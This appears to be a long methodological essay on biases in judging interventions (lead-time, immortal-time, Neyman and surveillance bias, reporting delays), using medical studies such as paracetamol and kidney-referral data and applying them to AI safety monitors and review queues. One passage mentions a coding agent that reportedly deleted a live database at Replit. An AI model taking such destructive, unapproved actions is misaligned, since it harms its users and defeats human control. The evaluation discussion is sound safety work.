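Patients did equally well whether they started the antidote within four hours or between four and eight. After eight hours, it became progressively less effective. Nobody assigned the delays at random, so some of the decline could reflect differences between patients who arrive early and those who arrive late. But we would expect this pattern if the liver were running out of glutathione, and it is harder to explain by differences between patients.

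Eleven of the 2,540 patients died. Doctors had measured liver enzymes before treatment in nine of them, and the levels were already raised in all nine. A reviewer who had only the files of the patients who died would therefore learn almost nothing about how well the antidote works when people get it promptly.

Other data show how overrepresented late cases are among patients with liver damage. *A cost effectiveness analysis of the preferred antidotes for acute paracetamol poisoning*, which concerns patients in Sri Lanka, gives pooled results for the intravenous form of the drug. Liver damage developed in 13 of 315 patients treated within 10 hours and in 67 of 322 treated between 10 and 24 hours. Late cases made up about half of all these patients but 84% of the 80 with liver damage. A doctor who saw only those 80 would see nearly the same mixture as the reviewer of the assistant's 50 reports.

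Specialist liver units are in roughly this position, because other hospitals send them the patients who got worse. Castanares-Zapatero, Dinant and colleagues (2018), in *Pattern of Paracetamol Poisoning*, reviewed 90 patients at a university hospital in Brussels that performs liver transplants. They included only patients who had waited at least 12 hours for the antidote and had serious liver damage on admission. Within this group, a longer delay did not seem to matter. Six of the 32 patients in the 12-hour category died, as did 3 of the 32 treated between 12 and 24 hours and none of the 20 treated later. The differences are small enough to be chance, but taken at face value they would suggest that the antidote is not urgent.

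Much of the effect of delay came before these patients reached the unit, because delay helped to determine who got there. Patients who waited two days and escaped liver damage never entered the data, and neither did those who got the antidote early and recovered. Castanares-Zapatero and colleagues do not make the mistake themselves. They were studying other predictors of a bad outcome, and they point out that most patients treated within eight hours never develop liver damage.

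The effect of delay also appears in studies that start with everyone who took an overdose. *Risk Factors for Hepatotoxicity Due to Paracetamol Overdose in Adults* covers 185 consecutive patients at a poisons centre, 25 of whom developed severe liver damage. When the analysis accounted for dose, sex and alcohol abuse, only the time from overdose to admission remained a significant risk factor.

A liver unit that admits only patients with liver failure also never sees the cases where treatment succeeded. *Low rates of hepatotoxicity among Asian patients with paracetamol overdose* describes 1,024 overdoses with a median delay to the antidote of 6.5 hours. Liver damage developed in 75 patients, but none went on to liver failure, and all 1,024 left hospital well, so such a unit would have seen none of them. The antidote can't explain all of these good outcomes, because a quarter of the patients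 had swallowed 5 grams or less, not far above the recommended daily maximum of 4 grams.

### A late case may still be treatable

For some years, doctors thought they knew how soon after a paracetamol overdose the antidote had to be given. *Intravenous N-acetylcystine* (Prescott, Illingworth and colleagues, 1979) reported on 100 cases of severe poisoning treated with it. Of the 62 patients treated within 10 hours, one developed severe liver damage, compared with 33 of 57 earlier patients who had received only supportive care. The paper concluded that treatment after 15 hours was "completely ineffective".

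A trial at King's College Hospital in London put that conclusion in doubt. Keays, Harrison and colleagues (1991), in *Intravenous acetylcysteine in paracetamol induced fulminant hepatic failure*, studied 50 patients whose livers had already failed and who had never had the antidote. They gave it to 25 patients chosen at random and gave the others a sugar solution. The typical patient entered the liver unit more than two days after the overdose, according to Critical Care Reviews' *Foundational Trials*, an online appraisal of the study. Twelve of the treated patients survived (48%), compared with 5 of the controls (20%).

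The two findings are compatible because they concern different outcomes. Prescott's team studied whether the antidote prevented liver damage. In the London trial, the treated patients' livers recovered no faster than those of the other patients, but fewer treated patients developed brain swelling or needed drugs to keep up their blood pressure. By the second day, the antidote could no longer prevent liver injury, but it seems it could still save some patients. An evaluator who judged the late treatment only by liver tests would have missed this benefit.

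This is a single small trial. The 95% confidence interval for the difference in survival runs from 3 to 53 percentage points, and if one of the 12 treated survivors had died, the result would have missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. The staff also knew from the smell who was getting the antidote. But the investigators counted two treated patients who received transplants as deaths, which biases the result against the drug. Heard, who reviewed the evidence 17 years later, found no larger trial but considered it clear that the antidote improves the chances of patients with liver failure. That seems a little too confident for a trial of 50 patients, even with a supporting retrospective study, although the drug is cheap and fairly safe, so there is little reason to withhold it.

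An evaluator should therefore judge separately for each outcome whether a case arrived too late. A warning that comes too late to stop a user from hurting themselves may still get them to a doctor sooner. If the company records whether harm occurred but not how bad it was, that benefit will not appear in its data.

### Late referral to kidney specialists

The window for treatment lasts hours after an overdose but can last years in chronic kidney disease, where patients often miss it because nobody refers them to a specialist. Early referral gives doctors time to treat anaemia and high blood pressure, explain the options, and prepare a blood vessel for dialysis, which filters the blood when the kidneys no longer can.

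The UK Renal Registry's *Referral to Nephrology Services of Patients Starting Renal Replacement Therapy* covered 4,478 patients in England and Wales who started dialysis or received a transplant between 1997 and 2002. It counted a referral as late if the patient first saw a kidney specialist less than three months before that treatment began. Thirty percent of referrals were late, and most of those came in the final month.

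| Survival, adjusted to age 60 | Referred earlier | Referred late |
|---|---|---|
| First 90 days of treatment | 94.8% | 89.2% |
| The following year, among those alive at day 90 | 88.5% | 81.5% |

If a clinic received mostly late referrals, its results would look worse than those of a clinic with few, even if both gave identical care. Among the registry's units, the share of late referrals in 2002 ranged from 24% to 56%.

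It is less certain how much of the gap in survival earlier referral would close. The late patients were older, and the registry lacked good data on their other illnesses. It did adjust for age and for haemoglobin, a measure of anaemia, and the gap remained. (Adjusting for haemoglobin may even hide part of the benefit, since treating anaemia is one of the things early referral is for.)

Not every late patient could have come sooner. The registry cites a British study by Roderick and colleagues in which 96 of 250 patients were referred late. The researchers judged 43 of those late referrals avoidable, and in 35 of the 43 a doctor had seen signs of kidney damage and not acted on them. Most of the other 53 patients had no symptoms until the end or a disease that progressed too fast. A campaign to make family doctors refer earlier could help the 43 but do little for the others, so counting all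 96 as failures of referral would exaggerate what it could achieve.

Late cases can also disappear from the data before anyone learns how they ended. In *Referral pattern of patients with end-stage renal disease*, Parameswaran, Geda and colleagues (2011) followed 2,490 patients at a public hospital in Chandigarh, India, three quarters of whom came late.

| After six months | Referred early (more than 12 months before treatment) | Referred late (less than 3 months) |
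|---|---|---|
| Patients | 388 | 1,868 |
| Recorded as dead | 9.3% | 2.7% |
| Lost to follow-up | 34.3% | 76.9% |

We cannot tell from the recorded deaths whether early or late referral was safer. Recorded mortality was lower in the late group, but the hospital lost touch with 1,436 of the late patients, most of them poor. Parameswaran and colleagues suspect that these patients stopped dialysis because they could not pay and died at home. If everyone who was lost had died, mortality would be 80% in the late group and 44% in the early one. The true rates lie somewhere between those figures and the recorded ones.

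The early group in Chandigarh also had more heart disease, strokes and nerve damage. Those illnesses had brought people to a doctor, who discovered the failing kidneys. So patients who reach help early can be sicker than those who reach it late, and comparing patients only by delay can mislead in either direction.

### A head start that looks like survival

Errors of timing can exaggerate an intervention's benefit as easily as they can hide it. Suppose two patients develop the same kidney disease on the same day and die on the same day in January 2022. One saw a specialist in January 2016 and the other in January 2020. The first survived six years after referral and the second survived two, even though the earlier referral did not prolong the first patient's life. Epidemiologists call this lead-time bias.

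Counting survival from referral can give patients who are referred early a large head start. *Early Referral to a Nephrologist Improved Patient Survival*, a Korean study of 1,028 patients, defined early referral as more than a year before dialysis. When dialysis began, its early patients had been seeing a specialist for an average of 62.3 months and its late patients for 2.9 months, a difference of almost five years.

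The remedy is to measure survival from the same point in the disease for every patient. *Early initiation of dialysis fails to prolong survival* (2002) did this for a related question, whether it helps to begin dialysis sooner. Earlier studies had counted from the first dialysis, which made survival look longer for patients who began while their kidneys still worked fairly well. Researchers in Glasgow used the records of 275 patients to work out when each one's kidney function had fallen to a fixed level. When they measured survival from that date, starting dialysis early did not prolong it.

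The UK registry's comparison largely avoids the problem because it measured survival from the start of treatment, when kidney function was almost identical in the two groups. The years that early patients had already spent with a specialist were not counted as part of their survival.

The same bias arises with AI monitors. Suppose an old monitor flags at-risk users ten days after the first sign of danger and a new one flags them after two, but the users who come to harm do so on day 14 under either monitor. The average time from flag to harm rises from 4 days to 12, so the company could announce that users now stay safe three times as long after a flag, even though the number of users harmed has not changed. The apparent gain disappears if the company counts from the first sign of danger, which does not depend on the monitor, because the time to harm is then 14 days in both cases.

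### Patients who had to survive to be treated

Immortal time bias credits a treatment with time that a patient had to survive to receive it. For example, suppose 30 of 100 intensive care patients die in the first two days. On the third day, doctors give a useless drug to 35 of the 70 survivors, chosen at random. Seven of the 35 treated patients then die, as do 7 of the 35 untreated patients.

| | Got the drug | Did not get the drug |
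|---|---|---|
| Patients | 35 | 65 |
| Died in the first two days | 0 | 30 |
| Died later | 7 | 7 |
| Total mortality | 20% | 57% |

The drug seems to cut mortality by almost two thirds because anyone who died in the first two days is in the second column. Among the 70 people still alive on day three, mortality from then on is 20% in both groups.

A company that phones at-risk users three days after the first sign of danger would get an equally flattering result if it compared the users it phoned with all those it did not. The London paracetamol trial avoided this error because the investigators allocated patients on admission to the unit and compared their outcomes from that point. Patients in both groups had survived long enough to reach the unit, so the comparison between them was fair, but the trial's survival rates do not describe everyone who misses early treatment.

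### A late look misses the short, fatal cases

Neyman bias occurs when an investigator studies a group after the worst cases have left it. Suppose that two hospitals each treat 100 people with a severe infection. At the first, which uses a good new drug, 5 patients die and 15 survive with a lasting disability. At the second, which does not have the drug, 30 die and 10 survive with a disability. A researcher who examines the survivors six months later finds that 15 of 95 (16%) are disabled at the first hospital and 10 of 70 (14%) at the second. The drug looks slightly harmful because some of the people it kept alive are disabled, while the patients it would have saved at the second hospital are dead and so are not counted.

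In the previous section's clinic, failures accumulated because they lasted longest. Here the worst failures end quickly, so a late review undercounts them. A review of current cases can therefore make a fix look worse or better than it is, depending on how long its failures last. An evaluator who doesn't know how long they last can't predict the direction of the error.

Kidney studies have a similar problem when they look back from the start of dialysis, because they omit patients who died before starting it. *Referral patterns in the CKD.QLD Registry* followed 3,775 patients in Queensland, Australia, from their first referral. Of the 722 who died, 598 did so before starting dialysis or receiving a transplant. A study that began with dialysis would have missed more than four fifths of the deaths. The registry does not show that earlier referral would have prevented them, and people with kidney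 disease often die of other causes. But a study that omits those deaths cannot be used to test whether earlier referral prevents any of them.

### When nobody calls for help

If an intervention starts only when someone decides to call for it, a bad result may mean that the intervention doesn't work or that nobody called for it in time.

The MERIT trial, which Australian researchers published in 2005, had this problem. It tested medical emergency teams, which are groups of hospital staff with intensive-care skills. Ward staff can call a team as soon as a patient's breathing, pulse or blood pressure crosses a set limit, so that it can act before the heart stops. The researchers randomly assigned hospitals to introduce these teams or carry on as before. They counted cardiac arrests, unexpected deaths and unplanned admissions to intensive care, and found no significant difference in the combined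 rate. But in the hospitals with teams, staff often had not called them for patients who met the criteria.

The result holds for the policy of introducing teams in those hospitals over that period. It is useful to a hospital manager deciding whether to set up a team, because the manager's nurses will sometimes fail to call the team too. It is much weaker evidence about what a team achieves once it reaches a patient.

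A trial could easily miss a useful response. Suppose a team prevents half of crises when staff call it in time, and staff call it in time for 30 of every 100 patients who need it. By the formula at the beginning of this section, the team reduces crises by 30% × 50% = 15%. A trial would need very many patients to distinguish that from no effect. If staff called in time for 90 of every 100, the same team would reduce crises by 45%.

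Reversing the formula, by dividing the overall effect by the share of patients for whom staff called the team, works only if the team would have helped the missed patients as much as the others and if setting it up had no effect on the patients for whom nobody called. Both assumptions are doubtful, because nurses may call first for the sickest patients, and the training that comes with a new team may improve care on the whole ward. It is safer to report the two parts separately and study why staff do not call. They may fail to notice the signs, disagree with the criteria, or fear a reprimand from the ward's own doctors, and improving the team would not fix these problems.

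### Review queues, bans and long conversations

With many AI safeguards, as with the emergency team, software or a user raises an alarm and a person responds later. Suppose a company's reviewers can handle 60 flagged conversations a day and 80 arrive. After ten days, 200 conversations are waiting, more than three days' work. If most harm comes within two days of a flag and reviewers take the oldest cases first, they will prevent a good deal of harm in the first days and hardly any by the tenth, even though they judge each conversation as well as before. An evaluator who looked only at how the cases ended might recommend retraining the reviewers, when the company needs more reviewers or fewer false alarms.

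Sorting the queue by urgency helps users but complicates the evaluation. If the worst cases go first, conversations reviewed within an hour may end in harm more often than those reviewed after three days. Quick review would then look dangerous, much as early referral did in Chandigarh. The evaluator can guard against this by comparing cases that had the same urgency score when the software flagged them.

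Some harms happen too quickly for a review after the event to prevent them. The coding agent that reportedly deleted a live database at Replit needed only moments, less time than any review queue takes. A rule that a person must approve destructive commands before they run can apply in time, so the evaluator should judge it separately from the later review.

Account bans are late in a different way. A ban can only change what happens afterwards, but nearly every file on a banned account will contain earlier harm, because that harm led to the ban. A reader of those files could easily think that bans never work. Suppose a fraudster uses the assistant to send 100 scam messages a day until the company bans the account on day 10, after 1,000 messages. If the fraudster would have carried on for another 20 days, the ban prevents up to 2,000 messages, and fewer if they open a new account. The outcome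 to measure is therefore what the same person does after the ban, under any account the company can link to them. Speed is worth measuring separately, since a ban on day 2 would have prevented another 800 messages.

OpenAI said in 2025 that its safeguards can weaken in long conversations. If so, a failure at the two-hundredth message has at least two possible explanations. The user may have been past the point where a warning could help, or a warning might have helped but the system did not give one.

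The number of long conversations among the complaints cannot confirm OpenAI's statement. Suppose a safeguard misses 1% of dangerous messages, wherever they appear in a conversation. If the misses are independent, the safeguard has a 1% chance of failing in a conversation with one dangerous message and a 63% chance of failing at least once in a conversation with 100. Failures would therefore cluster in long conversations even if the safeguard never weakened. A tester can check whether it weakens by inserting the same dangerous messages after 5 and after 200 messages of otherwise similar conversation and comparing the share that the safeguard misses.

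Suppose the safeguard responds to 95 of 100 test messages early in a conversation and to 60 of 100 later. It has become less reliable, but the evaluator needs outcomes from actual use to tell whether a late response does any good. If users warned late come to harm about as rarely as those warned early, late warnings still work and better detection would help. If they come to harm as often as similar users who get no warning, the system has to recognise the danger earlier, and making it more reliable at message 200 will achieve little. A test made up of single messages would miss this problem because every case in it is an early one.

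### Recording the delay

An evaluator can deal with most of these errors by recording the times of the first warning sign, the intervention and the harm for every dangerous case. The time of the first warning sign should come from applying a fixed definition to the complete log, whether or not the safeguard detected anything. The time of the intervention is when help reached the person, which may be much later than when the software raised a flag. The time of the harm is often uncertain, and a range of dates is better than a falsely precise one. The date when someone reported the harm belongs in a separate column because reports can arrive long afterwards.

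The evaluator then groups the cases by the delay between the first two times and reports the effect in each group. The result for the assistant might look like this.

| Delay from first warning sign to safeguard | Dangerous conversations | Harms without the safeguard | Harms with it | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 1 minute | 500 | 200 | 5 | 97.5% |
| 1 minute to 1 hour | 300 | 120 | 15 | 87.5% |
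| 1 to 24 hours | 120 | 48 | 48 | 0% |
| More than 24 hours | 80 | 32 | 32 | 0% |
| All | 1,000 | 400 | 100 | 75% |

The third column is the hardest to fill in, because a conversation without the safeguard has no delay to record. In a trial, the company can run the detector silently in the comparison group, so that it logs when it would have interrupted but shows the user nothing. The evaluator can then compare cases with similar delays across the two groups. The company may find it hard to defend detecting danger and doing nothing, but it could restrict the silent group to cases that already get some other form of help. Without such a comparison group, the evaluator can still describe how harm varies with delay, but should say that the early and late cases may have differed from the start.

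Cases that the safeguard never reached need their own row, because leaving them out would make the safeguard look better the more cases it missed. Every row also needs a count of cases with unknown outcomes, since late cases are often the hardest to trace, as they were in Chandigarh.

The share of cases reached in time, 80% here, should be reported separately. Suppose a competing safeguard prevents 99% of harm when it acts in time, but acts in time in only half of cases. It would reduce harm by about 50%, compared with the assistant's 75%, yet it would look better in any comparison limited to the cases each safeguard reached in time.

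## Comparing reports before and after a fix

A common way to judge a fix is to count the reports of harm from before it and compare them with the reports from afterwards. Each count is the product of three factors:

reports of harm = exposure × harm rate × reporting probability

In the running example, the assistant gets 1,000 × 0.40 × 0.50 = 200 reports a month without the safeguard and 1,000 × 0.10 × 0.50 = 50 with it. The safeguard cuts the harm rate (the risk) from 0.40 to 0.10, so harm and reports both fall by 75%. They fall by the same proportion only because exposure and the reporting probability stayed the same.

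Suppose the release that adds the safeguard also adds a report button to every conversation, and users now report 80% of harms. Use of the assistant might also double in the same month.

| | Exposure | Harm rate | Reporting probability | Reports of harm | Apparent fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the safeguard | 1,000 | 40% | 50% | 200 | |
| Safeguard only | 1,000 | 10% | 50% | 50 | 75% |
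| Safeguard and button | 1,000 | 10% | 80% | 80 | 60% |
| Safeguard, button and doubled use | 2,000 | 10% | 80% | 160 | 20% |

The safeguard works equally well in the last three rows. Dividing the count after the fix by the count before it shows where the error comes from:

ratio of reports = ratio of exposures × risk ratio × ratio of reporting probabilities

In the bottom row this is 2 × 0.25 × 1.6 = 0.8. An evaluator who knows only the 0.8 cannot recover the 0.25. Santoro makes the same point about rising counts. If reported AI harms double in a year, systems may be failing more often, reporting or detection may have improved, or twice as many people may be using the systems.

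### Dividing by use removes one factor

The company can usually get the growth in use from its server logs. Dividing 0.8 by 2 to correct for it gives 0.4, an apparent fall of 60%. The remaining error of 1.6 is harder to remove because nobody records unreported harms.

*Underwriting the Agent Economy* estimates incidents per unit of use for the whole AI industry. Its incident index combines AIID entries, lawsuits, and disclosures by OpenAI and Anthropic, and its usage index combines user numbers, message counts, business spending and the amount of text that models process. From 2023 to 2025, the incident index grew to 3.8 times its starting value and the usage index to 19 times, so incidents per unit of use fell by about 80%. When the analysts left out each data series in turn, the 2025 ratio stayed between 11% and 31% of its 2023 level.

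That test guards against one odd series but not against an error that several series share. If the AIID misses a growing share of incidents, as the analysts suspect, part of the decline is a decline in reporting. The company disclosures probably err in the other direction, since they include banned accounts and removed content, and a company finds more of both when it looks harder. The only comparison within a single company shows a much smaller decline. OpenAI's moderation figures grew 5.1-fold from 2024 to 2025 while daily messages grew 5.8-fold, a fall of about 12% per message. That is consistent with either a larger improvement hidden by better detection or little improvement at all.

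The evaluator also has to split the series at the right date. Mengesha and colleagues compared calendar years when they estimated how often chatbots respond badly to users who mention suicide or self-harm. From OpenAI's published tests, they inferred that ChatGPT gave undesired responses in about 60% of such conversations until July 2025, 20% in August and September, and 8% from October. The drops coincide with the release of GPT-5 and an update to it. Splitting the series at those dates would show a fall from 60% to 8%, a reduction of 87%. Their annual totals show harm per conversation falling by less than half, because most of 2025 came before the new models. The 87% figure is no more certain than the tests it comes from, but it is the right comparison for judging the new models. Mengesha and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot detect changes within a period, and that the available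 data often determine the periods.

### Looking harder finds more

Surveillance bias arises when people search for harm more thoroughly in one group or period than in another. Blood clots after surgery are a well-studied example. In the United States, the rate of these clots was a widely reported measure of hospital quality. Bilimoria, Chung and colleagues (2013), in *Evaluation of surveillance bias and the validity of the venous thromboembolism quality measure*, tested the measure on the insurance claims of 954,926 surgical patients at 2,786 hospitals.

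One study divided hospitals into four groups by how often doctors scanned patients for clots. The group that scanned least did 32 scans per 1,000 patients and found 5.0 clots per 1,000, after adjustment for the patients' risk. Per 1,000 patients, the group that scanned most did 167 scans and found 13.5 clots. It did about five times as many scans but found only 2.7 times as many clots, which is roughly what we would expect if doctors everywhere scan the obvious cases and some also scan less obvious ones.

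Doctors may also scan more because their patients get more clots. But hospitals with more accreditations and quality programmes gave preventive treatment slightly more often than those with the fewest (95.5% against 93.3% of the time) and still recorded more clots (6.4 against 4.8 per 1,000). More thorough searching is the more likely explanation, unless their patients were at higher risk in ways the adjustment missed.

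*DVT Surveillance Program in the ICU* (Malhotra, Goldberg and colleagues, 2014) is a before-and-after study that shows how selection bias can affect the evaluation of a fix. It describes a trauma centre in Virginia that began scanning the legs of every intensive-care patient twice a week, to find and treat clots before they travelled to the lungs, where they can kill.

| | Before routine scans | With routine scans |
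|---|---|---|
| Patients | 1,422 | 2,812 |
| Leg clots found | 18 (1.3%) | 78 (2.8%) |
| Leg clots that needed treatment | 9 (0.6%) | 47 (1.7%) |
| Lung clots | 22 (1.5%) | 21 (0.7%) |

The programme appears to have more than doubled the harm it was meant to prevent if that harm is measured by leg clots. The comparison looks even worse when only leg clots that needed treatment are counted, so restricting the data to serious cases does not fix surveillance bias. The count of lung clots, which the routine leg scans did not look for, suggests that the programme worked. The second group had 21 lung clots, but would have had about 43 if the earlier rate had continued.

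This is not proof, because other things may have changed between the two periods. The later patients had somewhat worse injuries, but that would tend to raise the number of clots, and the decrease remained after adjustment. Mortality barely changed, but lung clots are too rare for a study of this size to show an effect on deaths.

Similarly, when a company introduces a better monitor, hospital admissions or deaths among users are a better outcome to compare than the number of harmful conversations staff find, if the company is as likely to learn of those admissions and deaths with the monitor as without it.

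### Publicity and warnings

Publicity can change the number of reports even when nobody searches harder. In 2017 New Zealand switched 45,000 patients to a new generic version of the antidepressant venlafaxine. MacKrill, Gamble and Petrie (2020), in *The Effect of Television and Print News Stories on the Nocebo Responding*, counted the adverse reactions that patients and doctors reported to the national monitoring centre. The centre received 6 reports a month before any coverage. The average rose to about 26 a month during a run of newspaper stories in early 2018, and to 79 a month in the four months from September, when the main television news carried four items about patients who blamed the new version for their symptoms.

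The number of people taking the drug cannot have grown thirteenfold, so the rise must have come from the harm rate, the reporting probability or both. MacKrill and colleagues attribute it to the nocebo effect, in which people who expect side effects notice more symptoms and blame the medicine for them. If so, some patients really did feel worse, although the drug had not changed. Monthly reports of suicidal thoughts, which the programmes mentioned, rose from 0.4 to 24, and monthly reports of dizziness, which they did not mention, rose from 0.2 to 7. The reports alone cannot show how many patients felt worse because of the coverage and how many had the same symptoms as before but now reported them.

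The rise did not last. The month before the television coverage and the three months after it brought 24 reports in total. If the regulator had issued new safety advice at the end of 2018, it could have claimed a fall of about 90% in adverse reactions with no help from the advice. Companies often act at the height of public concern, so their fixes can easily get credit for the return to normal. (Regression to the mean, the tendency of extreme results to be followed by milder ones, adds to this.)

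Official warnings can have a similar effect. *Adverse Drug Reactions, Power, Harm Reduction, Regulation and the ADRe Profiles*, a review, notes that French reports of rhabdomyolysis, a breakdown of muscle, more than doubled after the problem received attention in 2001. *Selective serotonin reuptake inhibitors and suicidality in children and young adults* found that reports of suicidal behaviour among under-25s taking these common antidepressants rose steadily in the United States and the EU after regulators warned of this risk in young patients, and rose again in the years that followed. The study lists greater attention, online reporting and a wider EU definition of an adverse reaction from 2012 among the possible reasons, so the higher counts do not by themselves show that the warnings did harm.

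But a warning does not always bring in more reports. Hoffman, Demakas and colleagues (2014), in *Stimulated reporting*, compared real FDA alerts with sham ones. Of 100 drugs, reporting rose by at least 1% after 21 real alerts and 25 sham alerts, so they concluded that alerts have no significant effect on most reporting. This is a reason not to blame every rise on publicity. However, a supplement by Hoffman and colleagues lists drugs for which reports of the reaction named in the alert seem to have risen sharply. Total reports for a drug can stay flat even when reports of the reaction being studied rise sharply.

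In Europe, new medicines and some others carry a black triangle as a request that doctors and patients report any suspected reaction. The request has had mixed results. Segec, Slattery and colleagues (2020), in *Does additional monitoring status increase the reporting of adverse drug reactions?*, followed 11 substances for a year before and a year after they joined the scheme, and adjusted for the number of patients taking them. No substance showed an immediate jump in reports. For two of the five new ones, reports grew gradually, by 10% and 13% a month. At 10% a month, reports triple within a year, so an evaluator who looked only for an immediate jump would miss a large change. Reports declined for three of the other substances, and Segec and colleagues call the evidence for an effect limited.

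Denosumab, one of the two substances for which reports rose, is sold as two products, and only one of them had the triangle. Reports for the other product stayed level, which makes it more likely that the triangle caused the rise. An evaluator of an AI safeguard can look for a similar comparison, such as complaints about a product that attracted no publicity.

When no close comparison exists, the total number of reports is a rough substitute. In *Reported safety events from ultrasound enhancing agents*, serious events reported to the FDA for these agents, which are injected to make ultrasound images clearer, rose from 50 in 2014 to 350 in 2023. Serious reports about all products grew by 67% over the same years. Growth at that rate would have raised the 50 to about 84, which accounts for only about 34 of the 300 additional events. The rest could reflect more harm, wider use or publicity about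 these agents in particular, and this comparison cannot separate those causes.

### When more reports are good news

A rise in reports can also mean that staff have become more willing to admit problems. *The Role of an Interventional Program for Improving Pharmacovigilance* describes a campaign at a children's hospital to get staff to report adverse drug reactions. Reports rose sharply. Doctors discussed prescribing errors at meetings, and nurses began to check prescriptions and usually caught mistakes before a child received the drug, so children may well have been safer in the months with the most reports. Within a year, reports had fallen to their old level, which the study interprets as a sign that awareness needs constant effort. A manager who introduced a new prescribing system just after the campaign could have mistaken that decline for evidence that the system worked.

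McGregor (2026), in *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem*, argues that people in aviation report incidents because they know the purpose is to prevent a recurrence rather than to punish anyone. McGregor, who founded the AIID, thinks AI companies face the opposite incentive, because a frank written account of a harm may be used against them in court. In March 2026 a jury found Meta and Google liable in a trial over social media addiction, with about 2,000 similar lawsuits pending. If that verdict makes companies more cautious about what they write down, their internal incident counts could fall without any gain in safety. McGregor doesn't measure this effect, but it is plausible because companies already record many problems as complaints or bug reports, and a team could lower its incident count immediately by reclassifying incidents as bugs.

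An evaluator should ask the people who file reports what changed, and when. A new manager or a change in who reads the reports can affect reporting as much as a new form.

### Harms that nobody has reported yet

Reporting delay, the time between an event and its appearance among the reported cases, makes recent months look safer than they were. If only 60% of the reports about the latest month have arrived, the assistant's count is 30 instead of the eventual 50, and the drop from 200 looks like 85% instead of 75%.

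Reporting delays can make a useless fix look better every month. Suppose a company introduces a fix on 1 April, users still eventually report 200 harms from each month, and an evaluator counts the reports at the end of June. The count will be lower for each later month because fewer of that month's reports will have arrived.

| Month of the harm | Share of reports that have arrived | Reports so far | Apparent fall | Corrected count |
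|---|---|---|---|---|
| March | 100% | 200 | | 200 |
| April | 90% | 180 | 10% | 200 |
| May | 80% | 160 | 20% | 200 |
| June | 60% | 120 | 40% | 200 |

The correction is to divide each count by the share expected to have arrived:

expected final count = reports so far ÷ share expected to have arrived

For the working safeguard this gives 30 ÷ 0.60 = 50, and the fall returns to 75%.

Counting by the date of the report instead of the date of the harm avoids the gap in recent months, but it mixes in reports about earlier harms. With the delays in the table, 60% of reports arrive in the month of the harm, 20% in the next and 10% in each of the two after that. In the first month of the working safeguard, reviewers would receive 30 reports about that month's harms and 80 about earlier ones, 110 in total. The safeguard would then appear to have cut harm by 45%, while counting by the date of the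 harm would make the cut appear to be 85%.

The share has to come from older cases, whose reports have had time to arrive. The average delay among all reports received so far is too short, because it includes recent harms only if somebody reported them quickly. Statisticians deal with this by working backwards one step at a time. In the table's figures, three quarters of the reports that arrive by the end of the second month had arrived by the end of the first (60 ÷ 80). Of those that arrive by the end of the third month, 89% had arrived by the end of the second (80 ÷ 90), and 90% of the final total arrives by the end of the third. Multiplying the three shares gives 60% as the share that arrives by the end of the first month. With this method, even fairly recent months can contribute to the early steps.

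The method came from insurance, where companies must set money aside for accidents that have happened but for which nobody has yet made a claim. *Nowcast-It*, a guide to the correction for epidemics, traces it to Taylor's 1986 work on insurance claims and says that researchers then applied it to data on HIV and AIDS. According to *Estimated HIV Incidence in the United States, 2006–2009*, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention adjusts its counts of new HIV diagnoses for delay every year. Some adjustments are very simple. *People living with undiagnosed HIV infection and a low CD4 count*, an Italian study, assumed that by 2015 the records were complete for 2012, 95% complete for 2013 and 90% complete for 2014.

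The correction works better when delays are more regular. *Real-time analysis of the diphtheria outbreak in forcibly displaced Myanmar nationals* compared corrected daily counts with the final counts. Typically, 31% of cases were known within a day of the first symptoms, 61% within two days and 84% within three. Estimates made after one day were 7% too high at the median but ranged from 61% too low to 46% too high. After three days, the median error was zero and the range was 17% too low to 40% too high. It is therefore worth waiting before judging the latest period, even with a correction.

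Reporting delays can also change. Rosinska, Pantazis and colleagues (2018), in *Potential adjustment methodology for missing data and reporting delay*, found that delays in European HIV data varied substantially over time and between countries. A fix can itself change the delay. If the new button makes users report sooner, so that 90% of reports arrive in the first month, the evaluator will have 45 of the eventual 50. Dividing 45 by the old 60% gives an estimated total of 75, so the estimated fall is 62.5% instead of 75%.

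Public databases of AI incidents probably have long and irregular reporting delays. Mengesha and colleagues note that news articles about an incident often appear months or years after it. When a model released last quarter is compared with one released two years ago, reports about the newer model are still coming in, while those about the older one are nearly complete.

### Do stable biases cancel?

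Mengesha and colleagues argue that a trend can be trustworthy even when the underlying counts are poor, because a stable bias cancels when an evaluator compares two periods, as long as the method of measurement stays the same. For example, if users reported only 5% of harms in both periods, the assistant's reports would fall from 20 to 5, still a 75% drop. Chance would matter more with such small counts, but the evaluator would not need to know the 5% figure, which is useful because under-reporting is so hard to measure.

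The reporting probability is especially likely to change around the time of a fix, when the evaluator needs it to stay constant. A fix may include a new monitor, it often follows bad publicity, and a company may introduce it because of a new law. The changes can also be large. If a safeguard prevented three quarters of harm, a fourfold rise in the reporting probability would keep the number of reports the same. Reports in New Zealand rose thirteenfold with the television coverage, though some of that increase may have reflected real symptoms.

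Selection bias can remain in a before-and-after comparison even if nobody's behaviour changes. For example, users might report 80% of sudden harms and 20% of slow ones both before and after the fix.

| | Sudden harms | Slow harms | All harms | Reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 200 | 200 | 400 | 200 |
| With a fix that works best on slow harms | 100 | 0 | 100 | 80 |
| With a fix that works best on sudden harms | 0 | 100 | 100 | 20 |

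Two fixes can each prevent 75% of harm, yet reports can fall by 60% with one and 90% with the other. The probability of reporting each kind of harm stays the same, but each fix changes the mix of harms and therefore the average probability of reporting. Comparing each kind of harm separately solves the problem, provided that the evaluator can tell the kinds apart and has enough reports of each.

### New reporting laws

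A new legal duty to report can increase the number of reports from a date that the evaluator can look up. *Prescribing trends and spontaneous reporting patterns of adverse drug reactions*, a German study of drugs for attention deficit hyperactivity disorder, found a rise in reports between 2017 and 2018. It attributes the rise mainly to EU rules that made companies forward non-serious reactions to the European database. The research group's earlier studies also found that most of the additional reports were non-serious or came from consumers. This pattern can help evaluators recognize a reporting change in other data, because a real increase in danger would be more likely to raise serious reports as well. The legislation dated from 2012 but had a transition period until 2018, so an evaluator who looked for the increase in 2012 would have missed it.

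The dates are just as easy to get wrong for AI. The EU's AI Act has one duty to report serious incidents for high-risk systems, such as those that affect people's safety or rights, and another for general-purpose models that pose systemic risk. In April 2026 Santoro expected the Act's reporting provisions to take effect that August. But in July the EU postponed its duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028, according to the National Law Review. The Act will therefore probably not cause a jump in reports about those systems in August 2026. California's reporting duty already applies, and New York's begins in January 2027. McGregor writes that H.R. 9333, a bill that reached the US Congress in June 2026, would define many kinds of AI incident and create a path to federal reporting.

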